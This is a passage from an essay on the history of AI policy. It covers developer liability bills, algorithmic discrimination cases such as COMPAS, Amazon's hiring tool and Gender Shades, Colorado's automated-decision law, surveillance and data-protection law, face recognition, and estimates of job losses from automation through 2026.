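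Scherer would have let the pedestrian sue the designer, the builder or the operator of an uncertified robot. The institute's bill would hold only frontier developers liable, and would void contracts that shift this liability to their customers. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe in the next five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions. The bill creates no agency or certificate, so a careful developer could not qualify for lighter liability. It also creates no fund to pay victims if the developer goes bankrupt.

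The definition of "frontier developers" needs work. According to the summary, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The bill actually covers companies that have ever carried out a training run of that size and now have a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The bill's wording is safer because better methods let companies build more capable models with less computing, so a test applied to each model would miss some dangerous ones.

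The bill also rules out electronic persons, since an AI model could not own property or be a party to a lawsuit. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly, which removes the argument that worried Scherer about systems that learn after their sale. Nor could it cite the model's intelligence, understanding or intent. A developer would therefore owe the victims of a catastrophe the same amount whether or not its model was self-aware.

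## 2012 to 2018: discrimination by systems that learn from data

While Scherer, Tutt and Musk were proposing rules for machines that might escape control, courts, employers and websites were already using much simpler software to score defendants, sort job applications and choose advertisements. Some of this software treated black people worse than white people, or women worse than men. Most of the famous cases did not involve deep learning, although the usual account credits it with turning attention to these harms.

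### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began publishing in 2009, after paying tens of thousands of Mechanical Turk workers to check what each picture showed. It led to an annual contest. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and their programs then had to name what was in 100,000 new ones. A program failed on a picture only if all five of its guesses were wrong. In 2011 the best entry failed on about 26% of the pictures. In 2012 the entry by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, failed on 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

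The Toronto program was a neural network with eight layers and about 60 million adjustable weights, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. It learned from data which visual features to detect, whereas its rivals used code written by specialists to pick out edges, corners and textures, and learned only from that code's output.

The method spread quickly because a company no longer needed years of specialist work on each new problem, only a large number of labelled examples, which the big internet companies already had. Google bought the three researchers' small company in March 2013 and was soon using the technique to search its customers' photographs. Free software then let small firms use it too. By 2015 the best network made fewer errors on the ImageNet test than a person who had practised for it.

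In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label, which hid the error without correcting the network.

### Copying past decisions

A program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London discriminated in a similar way long before deep learning. Geoffrey Franglen, a doctor there, wrote it in the 1970s for the initial screening of applicants and adjusted it until it agreed with the human selectors at least 90% of the time. The selectors had been marking down women and people with non-European names, so the program did too. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview as a result.

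The program worked as Franglen intended. Its labels (the answers it was supposed to match) were the selectors' decisions, and the more closely it matched them, the more it discriminated. More examples or a better technique would only have made it match those decisions more closely.

Amazon made a similar mistake in 2014, when a team in Edinburgh began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported on the project in October 2018, citing people who had worked on it. The team trained the software on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. It learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers made it ignore those terms but could not rule out that it would find others. The software also favoured verbs that were more common on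 male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The Amazon story is a good example of how software can learn to discriminate from data, but it is weak evidence of harm. Perhaps no woman lost a job because of the software, and nobody has published its error rates. Amazon did not disclose the method either. According to Dastin, the team built 500 models that recognised some 50,000 terms, which much older statistical techniques can also do.

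The verbs are an example of a stand-in, a harmless-looking piece of information that is linked to race or sex closely enough to replace it. Deleting the column marked "race" or "sex" therefore does not solve the problem, because a postcode, a school or a first name may provide nearly the same information. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, measured the effect of one stand-in, using the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Information about a defendant's neighbourhood hardly improved predictions of who would reoffend, but it substantially widened the gaps in scores between races and between richer and poorer defendants. It is harder to decide whether to remove previous arrests, because they predict new ones well but also differ by race.

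### "Arrested?"

A search for "Latanya Sweeney" used to bring up an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record under that name. It did have one for "Kristen Lindquist", but searches for that name brought up none of its advertisements. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, tested whether this was a pattern.

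Sweeney took 63 first names that earlier research had linked to mostly black babies, such as DeShawn, or mostly white babies, such as Jill. She then collected full names of real people with those first names, partly from the web pages of people with professional degrees and partly from a site that indexes social media. She searched for the resulting 2,184 names on Google and on the Reuters website, where Google also placed advertisements. On Reuters, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the Instant Checkmate advertisements for black-identifying names and 48% of those for white-identifying names. On Google, 92% of the advertisements for black-identifying names and 80% of those for white-identifying names suggested an arrest. The differences were too large to put down to chance. The figures are approximate, because Sweeney gives the number of "arrest" advertisements on Reuters as 544 in one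 place, but her two groups add up to 599.

Sweeney's counts show a larger gap in how often a name brought up an advertisement at all. On Google, Instant Checkmate's advertisements came up for 366 of the 835 black-identifying names on her list (44%) and 66 of the 1,349 white-identifying ones (5%). Combining the two gaps, a search for a black-identifying name had about a 40% chance of bringing up an advertisement that suggested an arrest, against about 4% for a white-identifying name.

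This could have happened without anyone intending it. An advertiser could give Google several versions of its text, which Google showed equally often at first before favouring whichever version people clicked most. If people clicked "Arrested?" more often beside black names, the system would learn the public's prejudice from the clicks, which served as its labels. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had supplied the same texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first names, which would suggest that clicks caused the difference in wording. But Sweeney had no click data and left the cause open. Clicks on the wording also can't easily explain why white-identifying names got so few advertisements, since that depended on the company's bids and on whether Google accepted them.

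The system Sweeney described learned from data by adjusting the weight of each text according to its clicks. That takes no neural network.

### The COMPAS score

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS, a system for scoring defendants, in the 1990s. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes its 137 questions, which include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None of the questions is about race. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

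COMPAS did not use deep learning. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), which covers the pretrial version, describes a weighted linear combination, in which the program multiplies each answer by a fixed number and adds up the results. Anyone could have checked a score by hand if Northpointe had published those numbers. The company told the non-profit newsroom ProPublica roughly which factors the formula used, but withheld the calculations as a trade secret. Defendants therefore could not find out why they had a high score, whereas with a neural network even the makers may not know.

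In May 2016 ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants and set out its evidence in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched these with court records by name and date of birth. They treated scores of 5 and above as higher risk, and counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Among the 7,214 defendants they could follow for long enough, the results for the two largest groups were as follows.

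| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe replied with the last row. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a higher-risk score meant roughly the same likelihood for both groups.

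*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica had also made a mistake with the cutoff date for including people in its data, which inflated the overall share who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowers the numbers in the first and last rows but hardly changes the two middle rows, which are the basis for the accusation.

The COMPAS score was not very accurate for anybody. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated an experiment in which ordinary people read about defendants and guessed who would reoffend. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical model.

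A more serious weakness is that both sides used arrests as their labels. An arrest depends on what the police did as well as what the defendant did. If the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, as they could be with drug offences, then part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. The score would learn that difference, and Northpointe's check would not detect it, because the check compares the score with the same arrests.

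### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Suppose a score predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. The score flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group. It also meets Northpointe's standard, since three-quarters of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend.

In group A it must therefore flag 40 people, of whom 30 reoffend and 10 do not. In group B it must flag 16, of whom 12 reoffend and 4 do not. Group A has 50 people who will not reoffend and group B has 80, so the false alarm rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, in group A and 4 out of 80, or 5%, in group B. By ProPublica's standard, this score is unfair to group A.

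An attempt to even out the false alarms by flagging more people in group B breaks the other standard:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged, and will not reoffend | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Of those flagged, share who reoffend | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| Of those who will not reoffend, share flagged | 20% | 5% | 20% |

The change also harms 12 people in group B and helps nobody in group A. Alternatively, the score could flag fewer people in group A. To cut that group's false alarm rate to 5% while 75% of the people flagged still reoffend, it would have to miss 85% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's.

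Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment can escape this, using one equation:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 20%, for group A and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 5%, for group B. If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ. In Broward County p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score that met Northpointe's standard could not fully meet ProPublica's.

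*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that give a probability. It considers three conditions: a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending in every group, people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those two cases nearly does. The result also applies to a human judge who estimates the chances without software, so going back to judges would not remove the conflict.

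Somebody therefore has to choose a standard, and the right choice depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova calculated that if a higher-risk score added twelve months to a sentence, the gap in Broward County's false alarms would mean that, among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants served about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If a higher-risk score led to drug treatment or help with housing instead, a false alarm would do little harm. Northpointe's standard also has a strong argument in its favor, because a court that abandoned it would have to interpret the same score differently depending on a defendant's race.

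### Gender Shades

Deep learning was clearly linked to discrimination in face-analysis software. In their 2018 paper *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ said their programs used deep learning, while Microsoft referred only to advanced statistical algorithms.

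Light-skinned people made up 80% of one existing test collection and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They classified each face on a scale of skin types that dermatologists use. The programs misclassified 6% to 12% of the faces overall. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was never above 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women it was 20.8% with Microsoft's program, 34.5% with Face++ and 34.7% with IBM's.

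Unrepresentative samples can cause such a gap during training and hide it during testing. Training adjusts a network to reduce its total number of mistakes. If 950 of its 1,000 examples come from one group, a version that gets only the other 50 wrong makes fewer mistakes than one that makes 60 spread evenly, so training favors the first. In testing, if one photograph in 25 shows a darker-skinned woman, an error rate of 34.7% on those photographs adds only 1.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

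Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the companies' training data, so they could measure the gap but not establish its cause. Later results support the explanation that lopsided training data caused it. Microsoft said it had broadened its training data, and when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was under 2%. IBM's had halved to about 17%. Amazon, which was not in the first test, had an error rate of about 31%. Lopsided samples are thus easier to fix than biased labels, provided that someone measures error rates separately for each group.

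Deep learning put face analysis into ordinary products, and its opacity makes outside tests of them necessary. But it played no part in COMPAS or, by Sweeney's description, in the arrest advertisements, and Sweeney published within months of the ImageNet result. Those investigations relied on online searches and a public records request. The change during the decade came partly from more institutions buying software to judge people, and partly from researchers and reporters starting to check it.

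### Faces and language models since then

Recognising who someone is is a different task from guessing their sex, and the best early evidence on it came from the American standards institute NIST, which tested 189 programs in 2019. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different Asian or African American people than two different white people, although some programs developed in Asia did not have this gap for Asian faces. In December 2025, seven years after *Gender Shades*, Britain's Home Office published one of the worst results, from a laboratory test of the program that police forces used to search their database of faces. At one of the more permissive settings, the program produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, including 9.9% for black women. The Home Office had by then bought a replacement which, it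 said, had shown no statistically significant bias in testing, so the problem appears to be solvable.

Language models now do the kind of work the Amazon tool was built to do, and tests of them have given less consistent results. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, of the University of Washington, used three models to rank CVs that differed only in the name. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and women's names in only 11%. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several leading chatbots a more realistic hiring task, with details about the company. These models preferred black candidates to white ones and women to men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate was no longer enough. Karvonen and Marks cut the gap to below 2.5% by finding and cancelling the parts of the models' internal calculations that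 tracked race and sex.

The reversal may have happened because companies now train chatbots to avoid prejudice, while the older ranking models had no such training, but the two studies also used different tasks. Either way, nobody can predict the direction of a model's bias from the prejudices in its training text, so an employer has to test the model on the task it will be used for.

### Colorado's law

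In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on biased decision systems. It would require anyone who made or used AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the other duties, which included a risk management programme, a yearly impact assessment and a report to the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

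The law never took effect. Businesses called it unworkable, and the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), President Trump singled it out in a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law. Its founder, Elon Musk, had asked the state governors nine years earlier to regulate AI before it was too late. The federal government moved to join the suit, the first time it had done so against a state AI law. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that had passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6.

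One federal objection was that such laws force developers to take account of race and sex. The fairness proof partly supports this, because equalising false alarms between groups with different base rates can require a different cutoff for each. But a company can also reduce discrimination by collecting a better sample or dropping a useless stand-in, and neither step treats two applicants differently because of race. The duty of reasonable care could have required only steps like these.

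The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a company must tell people when such technology materially influences an important decision about them, and must explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them. They can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human review. The law creates no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking enforcement action. The law covers any computation that uses personal data to produce a score or ranking, from a simple weighted sum to a neural network. Its definition does not mention AI, so it avoids Scherer's problem of defining the term.

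Notices and reviews also let the legislature avoid choosing between definitions of fairness. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports at least 21 of them. However, someone who receives a notice learns about only one decision, which is not enough to show a pattern. Sweeney had to search for 2,184 names on two websites to find one, and ProPublica needed the records of a whole county. An applicant can correct a wrong employment date but, as Jones Walker points out, has no right to correct the score.

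Curl and Rozenshtein report that Virginia's governor vetoed a bill like Colorado's first one, while Illinois passed a law against discriminatory AI in hiring and California issued rules on automated employment decisions. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions and Colorado's new law both take effect on January 1, 2027.

Colorado adopted the detailed rules on November 19, 2026. A company may refuse a human review that is not commercially reasonable, but according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), it must support the refusal with specific evidence. Enforcement may be delayed. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the federal court to block the new law as well, and that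 the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on such a request. Even if the law survives, it probably would not cover a score like COMPAS, because its list of important decisions includes education, lending and health care but not bail or sentencing.

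## 2013 to 2019: surveillance and lost jobs

Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance came out in 2013, as did the decade's most quoted estimate of how many jobs computers might take. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hawking's article followed a year later. People worried about being watched or losing their work before the fear of superintelligence faded. Most of the critics were lawyers, journalists and economists with their own reasons to be alarmed.

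### Facts that nobody had disclosed

In June 2013 The Guardian reported that a secret court had ordered the telephone company Verizon to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of its customers' calls. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, had copied the order along with many other documents. The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Officials answered that nobody was listening to the calls. They could also cite a 1979 Supreme Court decision that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company.

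A list of calls can reveal a lot about a person. Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler, at Stanford, collected phone records from several hundred volunteers. One had called cardiologists, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, so the researchers concluded that this person had an irregular heartbeat.

A program can infer private traits of millions of people. In March 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of 58,000 Facebook users who had shared their "Likes", the pages they had clicked to show approval, and had answered questions about themselves. The program reduced each user's Likes to 100 numbers and learned from the answers which numbers went with which traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, it could tell which was which 88% of the time, though fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything openly connected with being gay. The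 statistical methods were decades old and involved no neural network.

The 88% figure is the chance of picking the gay man from a pair in which one man is gay and the other straight. A classifier that accurate could flag 80% of gay men while also flagging 20% of straight men. In a group of 1,000 men, 50 of them gay, it would flag 40 gay men and 190 straight ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. Even so, all 230 would be in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality.

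Privacy law mostly governed the collection of information, by requiring notice and consent, or by protecting what people wrote and said. It was not designed for facts that companies infer. An inferred fact is not collected from the person it describes, and people cannot sensibly consent to a conclusion that a company has not yet thought of drawing. American courts began to adjust in 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. The FBI had obtained almost 13,000 location points covering 127 days of a robbery suspect's movements. The telephone company held these records, just as it held the dialed numbers that police could obtain without a warrant under a 1979 ruling, but the majority thought location records revealed too much for that rule to apply.

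### Cambridge Analytica and the European regulation

In March 2018 The Observer and The New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had built a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends, so Kogan got data on as many as 87 million people. A program learned from the quiz answers how personality correlated with Likes, then predicted the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz.

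Nobody has shown that this changed an election. Kogan later estimated that his predictions were six times more likely to get all five of a person's personality traits wrong than to get them all right. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly ordinary. But the friends' privacy was violated whether or not the predictions worked, because they had never agreed to any of it.

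The regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the most that the old British law allowed. Ten weeks after the story broke, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Based on Facebook's 2017 revenue, the maximum would have been about $1.6 billion. The European Commission had proposed the regulation in January 2012, before Snowden's leaks, which helped it gain support. The European Parliament backed it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10.

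Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data and must say what it will use the data for. Stricter rules protect sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information that could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation also counts as sensitive. If regulators apply that ruling strictly, a list of Likes may qualify.

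Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. A 1995 directive contained a similar rule, but few people used it.

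The GDPR's limits on automated decisions covered only those based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could buy a score from a credit agency, have a clerk approve whatever the score implied, and argue that a person had decided. In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed much of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Lawyers had also disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the court decided that it did, in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. Defendants scored by COMPAS had received less information, because Northpointe kept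 its calculations secret.

Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. A law passed in June 2025 permits most of them as long as safeguards exist. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to justify such decisions by pointing to a contract.

### Faces in a crowd

Deep learning mattered much more for face recognition. FaceNet, which Google researchers described in 2015, turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers. Training uses two pictures of the same person and one of somebody else, and adjusts the network's weights until the numbers for the matching pictures are closer to each other than to those for the third. The trained network can compare people who were not in its training data. To identify a stranger in the street, the police then need only a camera, a collection of named photographs,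 such as passport or arrest pictures, and a cutoff for how close a match must be.

Police officers have always been free to look at people in public, but they could not recognise everyone, remember each sighting or search their memories years later. Much of the privacy people had in a city depended on these limits rather than on any law.

South Wales Police used facial recognition to scan the crowds at the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017. Of the 2,470 alerts, 2,297 were wrong. Almost nobody in a football crowd is on a watch list, so even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than real matches. The software has since improved, and London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Some programs still make more mistakes with black and Asian faces, but accuracy is becoming a weaker objection. The objection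 to surveillance remains, because a more accurate system is better at following people to a protest or a clinic.

The most extreme case was in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. From about 2017 the authorities there detained, by most outside estimates, a million or more Uighurs and other Muslims in what China called vocational training centres. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined information from checkpoints, face-recognition cameras, phones and officers' home visits. Human Rights Watch examined the system's phone app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity or avoided their neighbours. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the centres and arrested another 706.

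The cameras could identify far more people than human guards could, but the platform's rules seem to have been crude. Human Rights Watch found simple conditions in the app. For example, officers were to investigate when a car's driver was not its registered owner. Two-thirds of the people the platform flagged that week lost their freedom because officials chose to act on its list. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies over Xinjiang, including Megvii, which makes the Face++ software that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested.

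In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition. The city's supervisors passed the ordinance eight to one, and it also required their approval for other surveillance equipment. It did not cover private companies or federal officers at the airport. The police were not using the technology at the time, so the ban had little immediate effect on them. Oakland, Boston and others followed, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to many private businesses. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The same year the city's voters allowed the police to use drones and new cameras with less oversight.

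The rules in late 2026 differ widely from place to place. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has barred the police from using live face recognition in public, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. The police can search for a face in recorded footage under looser conditions. The Act also forbids companies to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as the American firm Clearview AI did.

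The United States has no general federal law on face recognition. By the end of 2024, about fifteen states had limited police use of it. Since 2008, Illinois has let people sue companies that take their face data without written consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle such a suit. City bans do not bind federal agencies, and in 2025 immigration officers began using a phone app that identifies people they stop. British police rely on general powers to use face recognition, and the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025. Chinese rules that took effect in June 2025 require companies to offer an alternative to face checks, but they allow cameras in public places for public security, the same justification given for the system in Xinjiang.

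### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The best-known number in the debate about jobs comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They assumed that, given enough data, computers could take over almost any task that did not require handling objects in untidy surroundings, creativity, or social skills such as persuading or caring for people.

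Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne took descriptions of 702 occupations, which covered 138 million American jobs, from O\*NET, a Labor Department database. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they were most confident about and labelled each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They also chose nine O\*NET ratings that measured bottlenecks to automation, such as originality, negotiation and manual dexterity. On the dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb rates low and open-heart surgery rates high.

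A program then learned how the labels depended on the ratings. It gave each occupation a number, *f*, that was high if its ratings resembled those of occupations labelled 1, and turned this into a probability:

probability of computerisation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives 50%, and an *f* of 2 gives 88%. To test the program, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it gave the one labelled 1 the higher probability about 89% of the time. They then ran it on all 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 70% made up 47% of employment, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19% of employment was at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

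The test showed that the nine ratings could predict the group's opinions, much as the program at St George's could predict the selectors', but not that the opinions were right, which only experience could show. Frey and Osborne acknowledged other limits. They were estimating what technology could do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost. They left out wages, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. Headlines often misreported the result as a forecast that robots would take half of all work.

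### How the OECD reached 9%

In May 2016 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a reply by the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of computerisation, but in a survey of what individual workers did, only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

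Arntz and her colleagues gave each American in the survey the probability of automation that Frey and Osborne had calculated for that person's occupation. They then estimated how this probability varied with the tasks people reported and with features of the worker and the job, and used those estimates to calculate a new probability for each person. Only 9% of American workers were above the 70% cutoff, the same as the average across 21 countries.

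Much of the difference comes from the cutoff. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a 72% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne would count all 100 as being at high risk. If 25 of the workers have a probability of 90% and the other 75 have 66%, the average is still 72%, but the task-based method counts only the 25.

The OECD economists were right that jobs in the same occupation differ, but their estimate of what computers could do was not independent, because their probabilities came from the same 70 labels. In a larger 2018 study, the OECD estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk and that another 32% would change substantially.

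### The White House report of December 2016

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which followed an October report on AI in general, used both numbers, putting the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or two at 9% to 47%. Shrinking and closing businesses already destroyed about 6% of American jobs every three months, while others created slightly more. Even if 47% of jobs disappeared over twenty years, that would be about 0.6% a quarter, a tenth of the normal rate.

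That comparison is too reassuring on its own, because cashiers whose shop closes can look for the same work in another shop, but not if no shop needs cashiers. The president's economists recognised this and said much would depend on how fast the changes came and whether they were concentrated in a few occupations. They expected the losses to fall mostly on people with low pay and little education. Using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, they calculated that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour were at high risk, compared with 4% of those paying more than $40.

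They proposed investing in AI, educating people for new kinds of work and helping those who lost their jobs, through stronger unemployment insurance and new schemes such as wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. They acknowledged that most of this would have been worth doing without AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a web summary, also said that AI might have no large new effects. A month later a new administration took office. In March 2017 its Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen".

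### What the job figures showed by 2026

Economists can now compare these forecasts with records from the years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million Americans a month and sorted occupations by how much of their work a language model could help with. They found no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% up to June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by 10% in the other three, a 19% fall in the exposed jobs relative to the others. Older workers had no comparable gap. The decline among young workers came from firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

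The pattern is similar in France. In October 2026 the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris reported that since ChatGPT's release, firms had given 28.3% fewer permanent contracts to people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% fewer in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. For people over 50, the gap was only 3.8 percentage points. Hiring of young people on all contracts also fell by 22.1% in exposed jobs and rose by 1% in the least exposed, so firms had not simply switched to temporary contracts.

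In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in the jobs that AI seems least able to affect. The Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics covers in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, used surveys going back to 2006 and found that most changes since 2022 were within the usual range or continued earlier trends.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
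| Ages | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 | 15 to 29 |
| What the researchers measured | Number of people employed | New permanent contracts | Hiring rate |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 | Six months before November 2022 to six months before August 2026 |
| Jobs most open to AI | Down 11% | Down 28.3% | From 3.2% to 3% |
| Jobs least open to AI | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4% to 3.3% |

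The French figure looks worse than the American one mainly because it counts new contracts instead of people in work. The number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% for young people in exposed jobs, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). An office that used to hire 30 young workers a year and lose 30 would now hire about 21.5 and lose about 23. Its young staff would shrink by only one or two a year, but people looking for a first job would find far fewer openings.

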